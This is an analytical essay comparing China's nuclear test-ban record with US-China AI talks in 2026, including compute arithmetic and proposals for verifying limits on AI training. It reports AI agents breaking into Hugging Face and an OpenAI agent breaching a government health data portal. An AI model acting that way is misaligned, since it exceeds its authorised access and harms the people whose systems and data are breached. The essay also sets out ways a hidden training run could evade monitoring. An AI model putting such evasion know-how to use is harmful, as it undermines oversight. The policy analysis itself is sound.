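American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the meeting was similar to the American one. This commitment remains the clearest restraint on military AI that China has publicly accepted, though neither government has explained what would count as control.

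After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The White House expected the next exchange by November, and the State Council in November. These differences are trivial, but the two governments evidently had no single signed text. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology in California.

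The channel has moved slowly since. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned a dialogue in Shenzhen, through which the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. After the leaders met there on 19 November, the newspaper reported that the two sides had agreed only in principle "to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation remained unclear (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

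On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. He also said, more broadly, that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes. The broader version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the quoted one probably would not. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a machine's plan in five seconds would count as involved.

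According to The Straits Times, Beijing's account of the meeting included calls for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. Xi had said much the same in Washington. These statements are compatible with Bessent's claim but do not confirm the military part. The three-power declaration with Putin of the same day has no point on AI. Until China publishes its own wording, the understanding is weaker evidence of Chinese consent than the Lima statement or the five powers' 2016 statement on nuclear explosions.

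### Four predictions and their scores

The test ban record suggests four predictions about AI. Each needs an outcome that would count against it.

1. China will join general declarations early. Repeated refusals of statements that most governments sign would count against this.
2. China will not bind itself until the United States does. A binding limit on AI that China ratified ahead of Washington would count against this.
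3. China will agree to monitoring and install the equipment, then take years to release the data. A Chinese part of a monitoring scheme that worked on schedule would count against this.
4. China will refuse monitoring devices close to its most sensitive work. Such a device in a Chinese data centre or weapons laboratory would count against this.

| Prediction | Evidence by late November 2026 | Score |
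|---|---|---|
| Joins declarations early | Joined four of seven multilateral statements, including the first in each series | Partly right |
| Waits for Washington before binding itself | Ratified the WAICO agreement without the United States, but it sets no limits | Wrong as a general rule, untested for limits |
| Cooperates slowly on monitoring | No monitoring scheme exists, and the incident channel is two months old | Untested |
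| Refuses nearby devices | Objected to possible tracking features in American chips | Weak support |

Only the prediction about declarations has enough cases to tally. Predicting that China would join all seven multilateral statements would have been right four times, and so would predicting that it would do whatever the United States did. A rule that China joins civilian texts and avoids military ones fits five cases, but such a rule is easy to invent after seeing the results, and seven cases cannot confirm it. The United States joined five of the seven, so China's willingness to sign is not unusual for a leading AI power.

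The table offers little evidence that China simply follows Washington. China stayed out of the Blueprint for Action although the United States joined, and it signed in Paris although the United States refused. The test ban record shows only that China withheld its consent to a treaty that would have limited its weapons programme while its main rival was doing the same. The WAICO agreement limits nothing, so by ratifying it first China gained standing as a founder without restricting its military. The prediction still stands for agreements that impose real limits, but no AI text yet tests it.

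On monitoring, a two-month delay is too short to mean anything, especially as the United States shares responsibility for it. China's stations began sending data to Vienna 17 years after China signed the test ban treaty. A fair way to judge the incident channel would be to check, a year after the September summit, whether it has named staff, an agreed threshold and at least one message sent through it.

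The evidence on nearby devices comes from a trade dispute. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after members of the US Congress had proposed that advanced chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. China's reaction resembles its refusal of seismic stations near Lop Nur, which Yeaw described in February 2026, but there are other explanations. No government would welcome a rival's tracking device that it had not agreed to, and Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. China has not yet had to answer a proposal for devices that both countries would design and install on equal terms.

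### Where the comparison fails

The most useful public clue to China's attitude to the test ban was that it withheld ratification. AI offers no such clue, because no treaty that would limit China's AI development is waiting for its ratification, and its only AI treaty has already passed. Judged by legal formalities, China would seem more committed on AI than on nuclear testing, although it has given up less on AI.

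China was also in a different position when it signed the test ban in 1996. It had carried out 45 tests and may well have finished the series it wanted. In AI, it is trying to catch up with the United States, and it remains close enough to believe it can, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This makes any limit on AI harder for China to accept than the test ban was. The early 1990s may be a better parallel, when China supported a test ban in principle but opposed any treaty before it finished testing.

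A government can stop its own nuclear tests by giving orders to one weapons establishment, but companies build most advanced AI systems, and a government may learn of an accident late or not at all. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Then they would have to agree on when to notify each other. China may be better prepared for the first step because its regulator already makes companies register many public AI services before release, though this control does not ensure that the regulator knows what the systems do.

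Companies can also make AI safety commitments that their governments have not made, whereas only states can join the test ban treaty. In May 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit, where China did not sign the ministers' statement.

The incidents that prompted the channel involved American systems. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the channel had existed this summer, the United States would have had to send the first notice. Outsiders ask whether China is hiding something under the test ban, but the early record of an AI channel may depend just as much on how open the United States is about its own incidents.

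The largest difference between test ban and AI commitments is the physical evidence available to outsiders. Foreign seismometers can record an underground nuclear explosion whether or not the host country cooperates. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but it sends no signal that shows what the machines are calculating. The trained model is a file that a state could move to another building or country without anyone outside noticing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

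### How large a hidden training run could be

There is still a rough counterpart to the CTBTO's 500-ton threshold, because large training runs need many chips. The number of chips needed is

chips = *C* / (*r* × *u* × *t*)

where *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, *r* is how many operations a chip can do per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 manages, achieves 40 per cent of that speed, runs for 100 days and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

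| Operations in the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 410 megawatts |

A training run of 10²⁷ operations needs as much power as a small city and a site that would be hard to hide from commercial satellites. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, needs about as much power as a factory. Satellites could photograph the building without revealing its purpose. Running for 400 days instead of 100 would cut the number of chips to a quarter, and splitting the work between several sites would hide it further, though communication would be slower. These methods would make a training run harder to detect, as decoupling does for a nuclear test.

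Floyd expects the CTBTO's detection threshold to keep falling, but in AI, detection gets harder with time because better methods reduce the computing needed for the same ability. If that need halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in three years. That would require about 3,600 of the chips assumed here, and fewer if the chips were newer. An agreement would have to lower its limit regularly to stay meaningful.

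### What could carry over from the test ban

Researchers have nonetheless proposed ways to verify compliance with a limit on AI training. Scher and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

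*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance without exposing companies' secrets. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The paper warns that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested under attack. The approaches that rely on people would probably work worst in China. Few Chinese engineers would report their employer to a foreign inspector while the seismologist Youlin Chen is in detention after publishing research on nuclear tests.

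A device attached to the chips could work much like the sealed detector that engineers might use in a tunnel at Lop Nur. It would record short digital fingerprints of the data passing through, which reveal nothing by themselves. The company would declare what it had run, and inspectors would pick some pieces of the work at random, repeat them on machines both sides trust and compare the fingerprints. If a company had falsified a fraction *f* of the pieces and inspectors checked *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false piece would be

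1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5 per cent of the work is falsified, 60 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one instance, and if 1 per cent is falsified, about 300 checks are needed for the same chance. A modest number of checks could therefore catch cheating on machines that inspectors know about. The checks would not detect an undeclared cluster, so the whole scheme depends on counting chips.

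Some of the test ban network's best stations for monitoring China are in other countries, and China's AI chips could be counted from abroad in a similar way. The recording of 22 June 2020 came from Kazakhstan, and China had no say in it. Taiwanese factories make most of the leading AI chips, using Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory, so sales records in those countries could give a fair estimate of how many chips China has. Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad, whose owners could report very large jobs.

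American policy is weakening both of these sources. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply. The restrictions may slow China down, as intended, but computing that moves from a rented foreign data centre to a Chinese one, on Chinese chips, becomes much harder for outsiders to count. Washington is in effect giving up some of its ability to monitor Chinese AI from outside, as the Kazakhstan stations do for nuclear tests.

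The CTBTO has been building and running its network since 1997, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The United States and China could do something similar with AI before they agree any limit. They could start with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. Engineers from both sides could then try to defeat a monitoring device on a small cluster in a third country, much as inspectors practised on planted evidence in Namibia.

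The stoppage of China's data in 2018 and 2019 shows two ways to improve on that model. An AI scheme should settle operating contracts before certifying equipment, and it should publish each country's record, which the CTBTO does not do. Neither measure would force a government to send data, but outsiders would at least learn quickly that the data had stopped.

The treaty's 48-hour deadline for explaining a suspicious event and its 300-ton threshold for announcing chemical blasts would suit the AI incident channel best. That channel has neither. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo expected a much lower trigger, an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. A low threshold would produce so many notices that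 officials might stop reading them, while a high one would miss the early signs. A 48-hour deadline would also be too long for a program that can copy itself to other machines within minutes.

Some of China's AI promises, such as keeping a human in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, could not be checked by any of these means. Counting chips would not help, because the software is small, secret and inside the most protected system a state owns. Inspectors could watch an exercise with a human at the console, but a different version of the software could run the next day. Other countries would have to rely on China's word, as they do for very low-yield tests at Lop Nur.

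### How analysts read the talks

Chinese commentators tend to judge the AI talks by whether they keep US-China relations stable. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the lack of detail on AI competition and chips at Shenzhen was unsurprising, because Beijing was focusing on the broader direction of relations. On this view, a vague promise is useful because it keeps the two governments talking. Sha Zukang's account of the test ban is somewhat similar, in that he blamed the delay on American behaviour.

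Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more demanding, saying a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements turned into working arrangements. That standard is sensible, and China met it slowly with its monitoring stations.

American analysts are less hopeful about how far the talks can go. McGuire thought that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, though he saw some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. This is close to the sceptical reading of the test ban, that China will never limit a capability it considers critical. But Bessent's argument also rules out American limits, so a Chinese official could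 cite it as a reason for China to refuse limits too.

These readings imply different Chinese responses to a real limit on AI. If Sha was right about the test ban, China would accept one alongside the United States, and an American refusal would be the main obstacle. If the sceptics are right, China would find new objections even after the United States had agreed. The record on AI so far is not enough to tell which reading is correct, because neither government has offered the other a limit that would require it to give something up.

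George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested that the two sides build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade. The test ban shows that easy steps may lead to little, since China has long cooperated in Vienna but has not ratified the treaty. An AI dialogue could likewise produce regular meetings and a working telephone line but no limits. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
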